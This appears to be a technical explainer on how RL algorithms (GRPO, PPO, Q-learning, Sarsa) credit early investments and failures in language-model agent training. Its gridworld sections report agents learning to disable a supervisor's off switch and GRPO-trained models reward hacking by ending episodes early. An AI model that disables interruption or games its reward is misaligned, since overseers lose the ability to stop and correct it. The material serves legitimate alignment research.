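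Bereket and Leskovec found that the division can make predictions much less accurate in a different kind of task, where models are trained to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model predicts the true probability. In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest probability available, 1% or 99%. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with 0.005 or less for PPO, a related method called RLOO, and GRPO without the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 or less with the other three methods.

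A group of two predictions shows why. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model predicts 70% once and 90% once. The 90% prediction does slightly better when the answer is yes and much worse when it is no, so the 70% prediction earns more on average. But Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in groups of two, dividing by the spread leaves only the information about which reward was higher. The rare large penalty then counts no more than the frequent small gain. The 90% prediction gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favours it.

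This mechanism doesn't carry over to agents that get 1 for success and 0 for failure, as long as each attempt succeeds or fails independently. For example, in a group of two, the attempt with tests might have a 75% chance of success and the attempt without tests a 25% chance. The first is the only success 56% of the time, and the second is the only success 6% of the time. Their average advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so training still favors the attempt with tests. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same conclusion for large groups, including groups with random rewards. GRPO divides the gain in expected reward by a single number for each problem, so the order of the options doesn't change.

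The result in the prediction task depended on all the predictions in a group facing the same outcome. Something similar could happen to a coding agent if all eight attempts ran on a server that was slow that day. The division would then give some days more weight than others, as if each kind of day were a separate problem.

### What the algorithms in effect maximise

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) proved that if an attempt's weight depends only on whether it succeeded and on how many others in its group did, the average update is h′(p) × ∇p for some function h. Here p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, the gradient ∇p is the direction that raises that chance, and h′(p) is a number that sets the size of the update for that problem. For all the methods discussed here, h′ is positive, so they all favour the same choice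 on a single problem.

The plain policy gradient maximises p. GRPO comes close to maximising the arcsine of the square root of p. Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its successful attempts, comes close to maximising log p. Failures still affect rejection sampling because they leave fewer successes to copy. In the group of eight, it would train on the four successes, three of which began with tests, and so raise the share of attempts that begin with tests from a half towards three quarters.

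The table shows how much weight each method puts on one extra percentage point of success. The figures follow from Davis and Recht's formulas, and only the ratios within a row matter.

| Method | Problem solved 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Rejection sampling, limit of log p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

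These weights matter when the model applies one habit to several kinds of problem. Suppose it can't tell two equally common kinds apart, and writing tests raises its success rate from 3% to 7% on the hard kind but lowers it from 52.5% to 47.5% on the other. The plain policy gradient counts the gain as 4 points and the loss as 5, so it discourages writing tests. GRPO with groups of eight counts them as about 10 and 9.5, which slightly encourages it, and rejection sampling counts them as 80 and 10, which strongly encourages it. The choice of algorithm can therefore reverse what the agent learns about an investment, even though all three would agree on either kind of problem alone.

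The log objective also changes how the failure-risk discount appears. Its push towards an investment is proportional to the difference between the two Q-values, divided by V. When an obstacle comes after n steps with a known, constant hazard, the chance of surviving those n steps appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the earlier example, the agent with a reliability of 0.999 got a signal more than nine times as strong as the agent with 0.98. The ratio falls to about six under GRPO with large groups, and to only 1.3 under the log objective. The less reliable agent still needs more attempts for each success, about 11 compared with about 1.5.

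Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the reweighting on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In the limit of large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division, up from 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of the problems ended with an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation gave each problem a separate success probability, so it couldn't show what happens when a shared habit helps on one problem and hurts on another.

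Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. If a model could learn the best behaviour for every problem separately, they would all have the same optimum.

### Why long failures can get less blame

GRPO as published divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this reduces the penalty per token in long failed attempts. With an advantage of −0.5, each token gets a penalty of 0.0005 in a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.000125 in one of 4,000 tokens. In successful attempts, the same division gives each token more credit when the attempt is short.

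As a result, the update can discourage an early investment. Suppose that in the group of eight, the three successful attempts with tests take 60 steps each, while the failed one crashes at step 10. All four attempts without tests take 50 steps. If steps contain equal numbers of tokens, the three successes contribute 3 × 0.5/60 = +0.025 to the first action and the crash contributes −0.5/10 = −0.05, for a total of −0.025. The total for starting immediately is −0.02. The update now pushes slightly away from tests, although the attempts with tests succeeded three times as often.

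To remove this bias, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the attempt's own length and drops the division by the group's spread. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both versions. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made incorrect answers on the test problems substantially shorter. They also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, so the bias isn't confined to GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers.

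Fatemi and colleagues dispute this explanation because a longer response has more tokens to penalise as well as a larger number to divide by. They point instead to the token that ends a response. Training on a failed attempt makes all its tokens less likely, including that one, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. But this effect should cancel out on average if the baseline is accurate and continuing would have failed just as often, because the attempts that continued are penalised too.

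They make a similar argument for PPO when failure earns a negative reward. When λ is below 1, the loss averaged over the T tokens of a failed response is roughly −R/(T(1 − λ)), where R is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. If R is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the loss is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer.

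That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss formula already divides by length. The effect also depends on an inaccurate critic. If the critic had learned to predict −0.5, R would be zero and a longer failure would not lower the loss. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic lags behind because it starts near zero and a penalty slows its changes.

Their other experiments fit the pattern that successes shorten responses. When they trained the same model on eight problems that it could sometimes solve, its average response on four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose slightly from 57.0% to 58.4%. Length is therefore a poor measure of preparation, because an agent that works for longer after training on hard tasks may have learned to prepare or may just take longer to fail.

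If failure scores −1, a discount factor can reward slow failure even when the value estimates are perfect. Without discounting, scoring failure as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the best policy, because it only doubles the gap between success and failure. With γ = 0.99, however, a failure after 10 steps counts as −0.90 and one after 100 steps as −0.37. Suppose an agent can either make a serious attempt that ends after 10 steps or waste 100 steps and certainly fail. It should waste the steps unless the serious attempt has at least a 30% chance of success. If failure scored 0, it should make the serious attempt whenever that had any chance of success.

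Even when failure is scored as 0, the discount factor γ acts as an extra risk of failure at every step. With γ = 0.99, an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.999 would weigh preparation steps as if its reliability were 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989. Fatemi and colleagues note that training for language models commonly sets γ to 1, which avoids both problems.

### Retries in failed episodes

When an agent calls a tool, such as a program that runs its code, and the call fails, retrying is often sensible. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) examined how a multi-turn version of GRPO assigns credit to such retries. When a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, every tool call in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage, including calls that worked and retries that fixed an earlier error before the agent went wrong somewhere else.

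In the study, models were more likely to call a tool after a failed call than after a successful one, and retries were more common in attempts that ended in failure. Each retry makes the attempt longer, and longer attempts have more influence on the update because the method averages over all the tokens in a batch. The study proved that the sum of the advantages on a group's tool-call tokens is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more of these tokens per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed. Weighting attempts by length turned the sum from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

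As Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. Qwen2.5-3B kept calling tools about as often as before, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully.

A negative total doesn't by itself mean that training discourages retries. Suppose that after a failed call, the agent succeeds 20% of the time if it retries and 10% if it gives up, and that it retries in 90% of cases. If the group's average reward is 50%, retrying has an average advantage of −0.3 and giving up has one of −0.4. Most updates then make retrying slightly less likely. The rare attempts that give up make it more likely by a larger amount, because the same penalty changes the policy more when the action was unlikely. With the plain policy gradient, the net effect is a small, correct shift towards retrying. But this effect appears only if the agent gives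 up often enough in training, and the normalisations in GRPO can disturb it. A critic that correctly put the chance of success at 19% after the failed call would give retrying a positive advantage (+0.01) and giving up a negative one (−0.09).

The study's proposed method, TACA, raises the advantages of tool calls whenever their average within a group is negative, compares attempts with and without tools on the same problem, and keeps training on tool calls from earlier successes. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 39.9% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

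Removing only the first change lowered the smaller model's average on the mathematics benchmarks to 30.3%, which suggests that the negative credit did some harm in practice. The study didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and its largest model had 7 billion parameters. Its main experiments limited attempts to six turns, so they don't show how strong the effect is in tasks with dozens of steps between an investment and its benefit.

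## Does the algorithm treat the agent's own mistakes as part of the world?

Some reinforcement learning methods average over what the agent actually does after each action, so their training signal includes the failure-risk discount. Others value each action as if the agent will play perfectly from the next step on, which leaves the discount out even if the agent fails constantly while it learns.

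### Two ways to update a value

Q-learning and Sarsa are classic algorithms that differ in a single term. Both keep an estimate Q(x, a) for every action a in every state x and correct it after each step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state x′. Q-learning then applies

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)],

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in x′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Sarsa applies

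Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)],

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in x′. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which is the information that one update needs.

Suppose that at every remaining step of the online shop task, the agent can make either a sound edit or a fatal one, and that it makes the fatal one 2% of the time. Nothing else can go wrong, and γ is 1. At the last step, the sound edit is worth 1 and the fatal one 0. Q-learning passes the larger value back to each earlier step, so a sound edit is worth 1 however many steps remain. Sarsa passes back the value of the edit the agent makes next, which is 1 in 98% of cases and 0 in the other 2%, so a sound edit one step before the last is worth 0.98 on average. One step earlier it is worth 0.98², and with 40 steps still to come it is worth 0.98^40, or about 0.45. Sarsa therefore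 learns the failure-risk discount from experience, while Q-learning learns no discount.

Q-learning ignores only errors in choosing actions. If a server crashes at random in 2% of steps, whatever the agent does, the crashes lower the value of every action, and taking the maximum over actions doesn't remove their effect. Whether a mistake counts therefore depends on how the designer defines an action. If an action is a whole instruction, such as "rewrite this function", Q-learning counts a botched rewrite as one of its possible outcomes. But if each token is an action, the botched rewrite is a series of poor choices, and Q-learning values the state as if the agent would make better ones.

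### Cliff walking

The standard illustration is a grid with a start in one bottom corner, a goal in the other and a cliff between them. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, trained both kinds of agent on a version ten cells wide. Each ordinary move cost 1 point, reaching the goal earned 50, and falling off the cliff cost 100 and ended the episode. To explore, the agents chose a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move with the highest estimated value. The Q-learning agent learned to take the shortest route, along the cliff edge, while the Sarsa agent learned to keep a safe distance from it.

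With four possible moves, an agent at the edge steps off the cliff by accident 7.5% of the time. If it passes eight such cells and makes no other random moves, it falls in about 46% of its attempts. Walking one row further from the edge takes two extra moves, but the agent then falls only if it makes two bad moves. Since a fall leaves it roughly 145 points worse off than reaching the goal, the detour is worthwhile if it prevents a fall in as few as one in 70 attempts.

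The detour is an early investment whose only benefit is protection from the agent's own slips. Q-learning's estimates assume no future slips, so by those estimates the detour only lengthens the route. This assumption makes Q-learning underrate precautions as well as overrate distant rewards. An unreliable agent trained this way could therefore invest too much in pursuing distant rewards and too little in precautions.

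Both algorithms are correct by their own standards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa with a fixed rate of random moves converges to the values of that partly random policy, while Q-learning converges to the values of the best policy. The edge path is best for an agent that never moves at random. If the designer gradually reduces the rate of random moves to zero, Sarsa also learns the edge path.

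### Whisky and gold

In cliff walking, the agent slips at a fixed rate. A harder test is whether an agent will avoid an action that would make it less reliable later. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid to test this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the way. If the agent drinks it, its exploration rate rises to 0.9 for the rest of the episode, so nine out of ten moves are random and the agent goes in the direction it chose only about a third of the time. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

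"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two versions of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning. One version kept the Q-learning update and the other used the Sarsa update. Each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and the analysis dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The Sarsa version learned to walk around the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it and earned less.

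*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version of the grid in which the detour takes six steps and earns 44 points. The direct route through the whisky takes four steps, so it would earn 5 + 50 − 4 = 51 if the agent could still walk straight. Q-learning in effect compares 51 with 44, so the agent drinks. But drinking scores higher than the detour only if the agent then reaches the gold within ten steps in total, and an agent that moves mostly at random usually needs far more.

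To get this contrast, Leike and colleagues had to switch off one of Rainbow's usual features, which adds up the real rewards from several steps before taking the maximum. With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those steps include its real stumbling, and the update assumes ideal actions only afterwards. An update that includes more real experience before the maximum counts more of the agent's own mistakes.

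### When the executed action isn't the chosen one

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast to the difference between on-policy methods such as Sarsa, which learn from what the current policy does, and off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is the wrong way to divide the algorithms.

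Their framework adds a function, P(a | π, x), to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem. It gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state x when its policy is π. Normally this equals π(a | x), the probability that the policy chooses a. The two differ after the whisky, and also if a supervisor overrides the agent, a robot's motor is damaged, or engineers introduce errors by compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware. What an agent learns about such changes depends on its algorithm's objective.

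An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and moves towards those that earned the most reward. It doesn't model how the reward came about, so it accounts for every modification, both now and later in the episode.

Q-learning doesn't account for any of these changes to the agent's actions. The equation it solves contains the rewards, the effects of executed actions and a maximum over next actions, but not P. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning therefore converges to the optimal values for a world in which the agent always executes the action it chose. This holds even when the agent trains only in the modified world, as long as it keeps visiting every combination of state and action.

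For Sarsa, the answer depends on which next action the update uses, a choice that makes no difference in ordinary problems. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm Empirical Sarsa if it uses the action the agent executed, and Virtual Sarsa if it draws a fresh action from the policy. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning if its exploration fades to zero. While it explores, it would still keep away from the cliff edge, because its values account for the policy's own random exploration. They don't account for randomness that the whisky adds after the policy has chosen an action.

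Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to the agent's later actions but not to its current one. For example, if a coding agent tends to botch complicated edits, empirical Sarsa would include future botched edits in the value of writing tests now. But when choosing between a complicated edit and a simple one, it would compare their values as if each would be executed as intended. An evolution strategy would also count the risk of botching the current edit. Another weakness of empirical Sarsa is that its equations sometimes have no solution.

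Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a smaller whisky-and-gold grid, four cells wide and two high. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they made the drunken moves more likely to lead away from the gold. After drinking, an agent that tried to move right did so only 19% of the time. They also ran an off-switch task, in which the agent has to pass a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ends. Pressing a button removes that risk but requires a longer route. The cell represents a human supervisor who sometimes needs to stop the agent, so the designers want the agent not to press the button.

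| Algorithm | What the update uses for the next step | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available action | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Fresh action drawn from the policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action actually executed | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, since it compares total rewards of whole policies | No | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and drinks the whisky, which contradicts Leike and colleagues' explanation. An off-policy method can also be cautious. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduced G-learning, an off-policy method that kept away from the edge in cliff walking even better than a version of Sarsa did. Early in training, its update averages over possible next actions almost as if the agent would choose at random, and it shifts gradually towards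 the best action as data accumulates. Random moves near a cliff can take the agent over the edge, so cells along the edge get poor values at first. This caution depends on a schedule that the designer sets, and the agent's actual rate of slips doesn't directly affect it. By the end of the schedule, G-learning has become Q-learning.

The last two columns of the table show opposite results, which matters for safety because an algorithm that teaches an agent to protect its future actions from whisky also teaches it to protect them from a supervisor. None of the four algorithms did what the designers wanted in both tasks. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes get both results by deciding what to record. If the training data contain the move the agent chose, and treat the drunken stumble as part of the world, then Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa will avoid the whisky too. The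 designer could record the executed moves in the off-switch task and the chosen moves in the whisky task.

### What this implies for language models

GRPO and PPO learn from episodes the model sampled itself and never take a maximum over next actions, so the model's later mistakes should count in the value of its earlier actions. This is an inference, because Langlois and Everitt tested neither method among their four algorithms on whisky and gold.

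A coding agent can face a choice like the one about the whisky. Suppose it needs to find an error message in a huge log file. A careful search takes three steps. Copying the whole file into its context (the text the model can draw on) takes one step, but the clutter lowers its per-step reliability from 0.98 to 0.95 for the remaining 40 steps. The agent then finishes about 42% of its attempts if it searches and 13% if it copies the file. GRPO would compare success rates of roughly these sizes and favour searching. Q-learning with single tokens as actions would value both options at 1, and any small penalty on length would make it prefer copying the file.

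Some direct evidence comes from A2C, an older method that combines a policy gradient with a critic. Leike and colleagues also trained it on their off-switch task, where it learned to press the button, as an agent would if later interruptions lowered the value of its earlier actions. They didn't run A2C on whisky and gold because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

However, a policy gradient doesn't always maximise reward when something changes the agent's actions. In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, on a one-step problem with three actions that earned 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute whichever actions the policy had made unlikely. The evolution strategy exploited this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa averaged −0.46, and REINFORCE did worst with −0.54.

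The likely reason is that the policy-gradient formula makes the executed action more or less likely according to its reward, and these updates are correct on average only if the policy itself sampled that action. Language-model training normally meets this condition because the training data record the tokens the model sampled, and anything the harness does with them afterwards, such as rejecting a badly formatted command, counts as part of the environment. A mistyped file name is then one of the policy's own choices, with a recorded probability. The one-step problem also has no later steps, so it can't show how REINFORCE treats future mistakes.

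None of these studies trained a language model's weights on the whisky and gold task, but Gallego gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with a prompt that described the whisky only as an item worth 5 points. Under a fixed prompt, both models kept taking the whisky and never reached the gold. When they could review the rewards from three attempts and write rules for themselves, both switched to the detour within one round. The models had to write out all their moves in advance, so they couldn't correct their course after drinking. A language model can therefore work out from poor rewards that an action harms its later performance, but these models did so by reasoning about a written record rather than through gradient updates.

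Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on four other grids from the same collection. In one, the agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, which ends the episode. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. The agent loses a point for each step, so an attempt that ended quickly in the water scored better than a long one that never found the goal. Çağatan and Zhao think the models also mistook water for the goal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the models' own failures. Those failures still affected the comparison, because an agent that can't find the goal loses fewer points by ending the episode early.

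The main drawback of counting the agent's current mistakes is that it gives little credit to actions that would help only a more skilful agent. The agent therefore rarely reaches the situations in which it could acquire the skill. Q-learning is less prone to this problem because it uses the maximum value over next actions. A few lucky arrivals at the goal are enough to carry the goal's value back along the route, however often the agent goes wrong in between. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiment, a variant of GRPO that also compared individual steps taken from the same state didn't help, because the models almost never sampled a successful route. At 14 billion parameters, though, one of three training runs did reach the goal reliably.

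On-policy training also counts mistakes that come from random sampling. A language model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it occasionally produces a poor token that had a low predicted probability. Training depends on this randomness because eight identical attempts would give GRPO no learning signal. Operators may sample less randomly in deployment, which would make some of these mistakes rarer. Jensen describes a similar practice in which researchers often train simpler agents with random moves and then evaluate them without those moves.

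Suppose that half of an agent's fatal errors in training come from unlucky draws, and that careful sampling in use removes them all. Its per-step reliability then rises from 0.98 in training to 0.99 in use, and its chance of reaching step 40 without a fatal error rises from 45% to 67%. Its habits still rest on values learned at the lower reliability. Its precautions against unlucky draws would no longer prevent any errors, just as the Sarsa agent's detour adds two steps but prevents no falls once the random moves have stopped.

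## What happens when some failures are left out of training?

Many recipes for training language-model agents discard episodes that crashed or ran out of tokens, turns or time. An agent can't learn to weigh a risk that never appears in its training data, so discarding these episodes removes the part of the failure-risk discount that comes from these kinds of failure. Training only on successes, however, keeps the discount even though it discards every failure.

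### Why engineers discard episodes

A truncated episode has no finished result to check, so it usually scores 0 even if the agent was doing well. If a 60-step limit stopped the coding agent while it was fixing the last bug in the online shop, GRPO would give all 60 steps a negative advantage, including the tests that had already caught several errors. Engineers often see such penalties as noise.

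In *IMAgent*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that answers questions about several images by zooming in on parts of them. They left an attempt out of the policy update if it exceeded five rounds of tool use or 20,480 tokens, or gave no answer. Such attempts had made training unstable, and penalising them might also have discouraged long exploration.

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes a web-research agent with only 4 billion parameters, trained with a stricter set of filters. The developers remove failures caused by the environment, such as server errors, or by formatting mistakes, such as a missing bracket. They also remove very long failures, because the fatal mistake could be anywhere in them, and very short successes, because they teach little. Performance fell when they switched off either the formatting filter or the length filter. Their explanation is that penalties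 for small mistakes also fell on correct steps, so the agent learned to avoid useful exploration and became short-sighted. If so, keeping every failure can also teach an agent to invest too little.

### What training maximises without truncated episodes

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of dropping truncated attempts from both policy and critic training in PPO. Let R be the final reward and C the event that an attempt at a given problem finishes within the limit. A critic that minimises squared error learns the average reward in its data, which is E[R] if the data include all attempts and E[R | C] if they include only finished ones.

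Now treat a whole attempt τ as a single action that the policy chooses with probability π(τ). The average reward among finished attempts is

E[R | C] = Σ π(τ) R(τ) / P(C),

where the sum runs over finished attempts. P(C) is the sum of π(τ) over the same attempts, so the quotient rule gives

∇E[R | C] = Σ ∇π(τ) R(τ) / P(C) − E[R | C] × Σ ∇π(τ) / P(C).

Since ∇π(τ) = π(τ) ∇log π(τ), the two terms combine into

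∇E[R | C] = Σ (π(τ) / P(C)) × (R(τ) − E[R | C]) × ∇log π(τ).

The right-hand side is the average policy-gradient update over finished attempts, with the filtered critic's prediction as the baseline. Training therefore maximises the reward among finished attempts. If truncated attempts score 0, the overall reward is P(C) × E[R | C], and training raises only the second factor, so it no longer pushes the agent to finish more often.

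Suppose the coding agent has a limit of 60 steps and can either prepare at length or start work immediately. If it prepares at length, it finishes 40% of its attempts and the shop works in 80% of those, an overall success rate of 32%. If it starts immediately, it finishes 90% and the shop works in 60% of those, an overall success rate of 54%. It should start immediately, but leaving the truncated attempts out of training changes the measured success rates to 80% for long preparation and 60% for an immediate start, so training favours long preparation.

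This kind of filtering overrates preparation that uses up the agent's steps, but it also underrates preparation that saves them. Suppose that reading the documentation shortens the work and raises the share of attempts that finish from 60% to 90%, while 70% of finished attempts pass either way. Reading then raises the success rate from 42% to 63%, but the filtered data show no benefit.

The derivation treats a whole attempt as one action. A critic that predicts value at every token has a similar bias, because it learns the average reward of only the finished continuations from each point. The exact identity may not hold in that case.

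### The EasyPPO experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, using 200 generated coding problems. Each batch contained 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt. When they dropped truncated attempts from the training of both networks, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of truncated attempts approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. The reward repeatedly collapsed when they kept all the attempts.

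Their partial remedy leaves truncated attempts out of the policy update but keeps them in the critic's training data. The baseline is then E[R], and the average update over finished attempts becomes

∇E[R | C] + (E[R | C] − E[R]) × ∇log P(C).

The second term pushes the agent to finish more often whenever finished attempts score better than the average attempt. If truncated attempts score 0, the remedy keeps only part of the push to finish found in the gradient of E[R]. Measured relative to the push for better finished attempts, the share it keeps equals the truncation rate. For example, it keeps a tenth of the push to finish if 10% of attempts hit the limit, and nine tenths if 90% do.

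Leaving an attempt out of the policy update has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, which treats it as being as good as the baseline. The table uses this to compare the three options for the agent with the 60-step limit, which at first chooses long preparation in half its attempts. The last column assumes an accurate critic and fixed finishing and passing rates for each choice.

| Truncated attempts | What each one counts as at first | Long preparation | Immediate start | Where training leads |
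|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for both networks | 0 | 32% | 54% | Never prepares at length, succeeds 54% of the time |
| Kept for the critic only | Average of all attempts (43%) | 57.8% | 58.3% | Prepares at length in 45% of attempts, succeeds 44% of the time |
| Dropped from both | Average of finished attempts (66%) | 71.7% | 60.6% | Always prepares at length, succeeds 32% of the time |

Keeping truncated attempts for the critic gave the highest reward of the three options and the lowest truncation overall, although truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160. The experiment ran each option only once. When Zhou and colleagues later ran this option three times on the coding problems, two of the runs collapsed. None of the three runs collapsed with the full EasyPPO method, which also gives less weight to problems with noisy rewards and trains the critic in smaller batches.

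When the comparison was repeated on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, dropping truncated attempts from both networks again increased truncation and lowered the scores. The partial remedy at first did about as well as keeping every attempt, but later collapsed. These results support the derivation, but they don't show that keeping truncated attempts is enough to make training stable.

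### Evidence from other recipes

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Under a masking method called Adv-Mask-Before, more answers were truncated and overall training accuracy fell, while accuracy among finished answers kept rising. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of similar projects, the Skywork developers decided not to mask truncated answers. In *PAEC* (2026), where truncated answers could not reliably earn a reward, about a tenth of answers hit the length limit at first, and that share fell as the model adapted.

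Masking can also be partial. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on coding problems and varied the share of truncated attempts they masked. They masked an attempt only if it reached the limit without giving a wrong answer or repeating itself. The masked attempts still counted towards the group's average reward, as in the middle row of the table.

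With more masking, answers got longer faster and settled closer to the length limit. Masking 30% of the eligible attempts made answers lengthen about as fast as masking all of them. Performance reached an early peak sooner with heavier masking, but that peak was lower than with lighter masking. Training was more stable and ended with better performance when only some truncated attempts were masked, rather than all or none.

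Longer answers are less of a problem if the operator later raises the limit. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and then tested it with twice that limit. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 23.3% to 24.0%, while models trained with standard GRPO and another variant of it stayed at 19.3% and 20.4%. The full method also included other changes, so masking may not explain the whole difference. But the result illustrates why the right treatment of a truncated attempt depends on whether the same limit will apply in use. If it will, the attempt is a real failure and should count as 0. Otherwise, it should count as its chance of succeeding with more room.

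*AgentOmnia* (2026), a recipe from Huawei for training agents that use tools, warns that masking truncated episodes may bias an agent towards longer responses. It instead discards a truncated episode only if it passes simple checks, such as one for repeated tool calls, and gives the others a negative reward. This penalises an agent that keeps repeating itself, but one that prepares for too long without repetition would still face no penalty for being truncated.

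### Failures caused by the environment

*AgentOmnia* also discards episodes that fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a temporary server failure, an unexpected shutdown or a timeout while computing the reward. If such faults ruin 10% of attempts whatever the agent does, discarding those attempts removes noise without changing which choice looks best.

However, longer episodes usually give faults more time to occur. Suppose that each step carries a 0.5% risk of a server fault, and that 50 extra steps of preparation raise the success rate of fault-free attempts from 70% to 80%. An attempt of 50 steps avoids faults 78% of the time, and one of 100 steps 61% of the time. The preparation therefore lowers the success rate across all attempts from 54.5% to 48.5%, although the rate in the filtered data rises by 10 points. The filtered comparison is the better guide if the faults come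 from a temporary problem with the training servers, but if websites will fail just as often when people use the agent, training on the filtered data will teach it to prepare too much.

It can also be hard to tell whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. The filter in *AgentCPM-Explore* treats a tool call that takes too long as an environmental fault. A coding agent could cause such a delay itself by running a program that never ends, and a similar filter would remove the penalty for the agent's mistake. The developers report that environmental noise made training collapse quickly while they were building their infrastructure, but they don't show a controlled comparison for this filter.

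### Treating a time limit as an interruption

Researchers who train simulated robots faced a similar problem earlier. They often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the robot can start again from a different position, even though the task has no time limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right way to treat these cutoffs depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

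If a time limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time remains. In one test problem, a driver is stuck in a slow queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place half of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With one place to go and one move left, the driver should overtake, because that is more likely to reach the exit. With unlimited time, the driver should stay in the queue, which is certain to reach the exit eventually. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adapt its choices accordingly, while standard agents learned fixed strategies that differed from run to run.

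If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should treat a timeout as an interruption. After a step with reward r that leads to state x′, the critic learns from the target

r, if the environment itself ended the episode, or

r + γV(x′), in all other cases, including a timeout.

Bootstrapping means using the estimate V(x′) in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet received. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot that trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found large improvements on other simulated walking tasks. Milosevic and colleagues describe the method as standard practice for off-policy algorithms.

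Bootstrapping keeps more of the failure-risk discount than masking does. Suppose the coding agent reaches its limit at step 60 and the critic estimates a 70% chance of success if it continued. The attempt then counts as 0.7, which still includes the risk of fatal errors after step 60 and leaves out only the risk of running out of steps.

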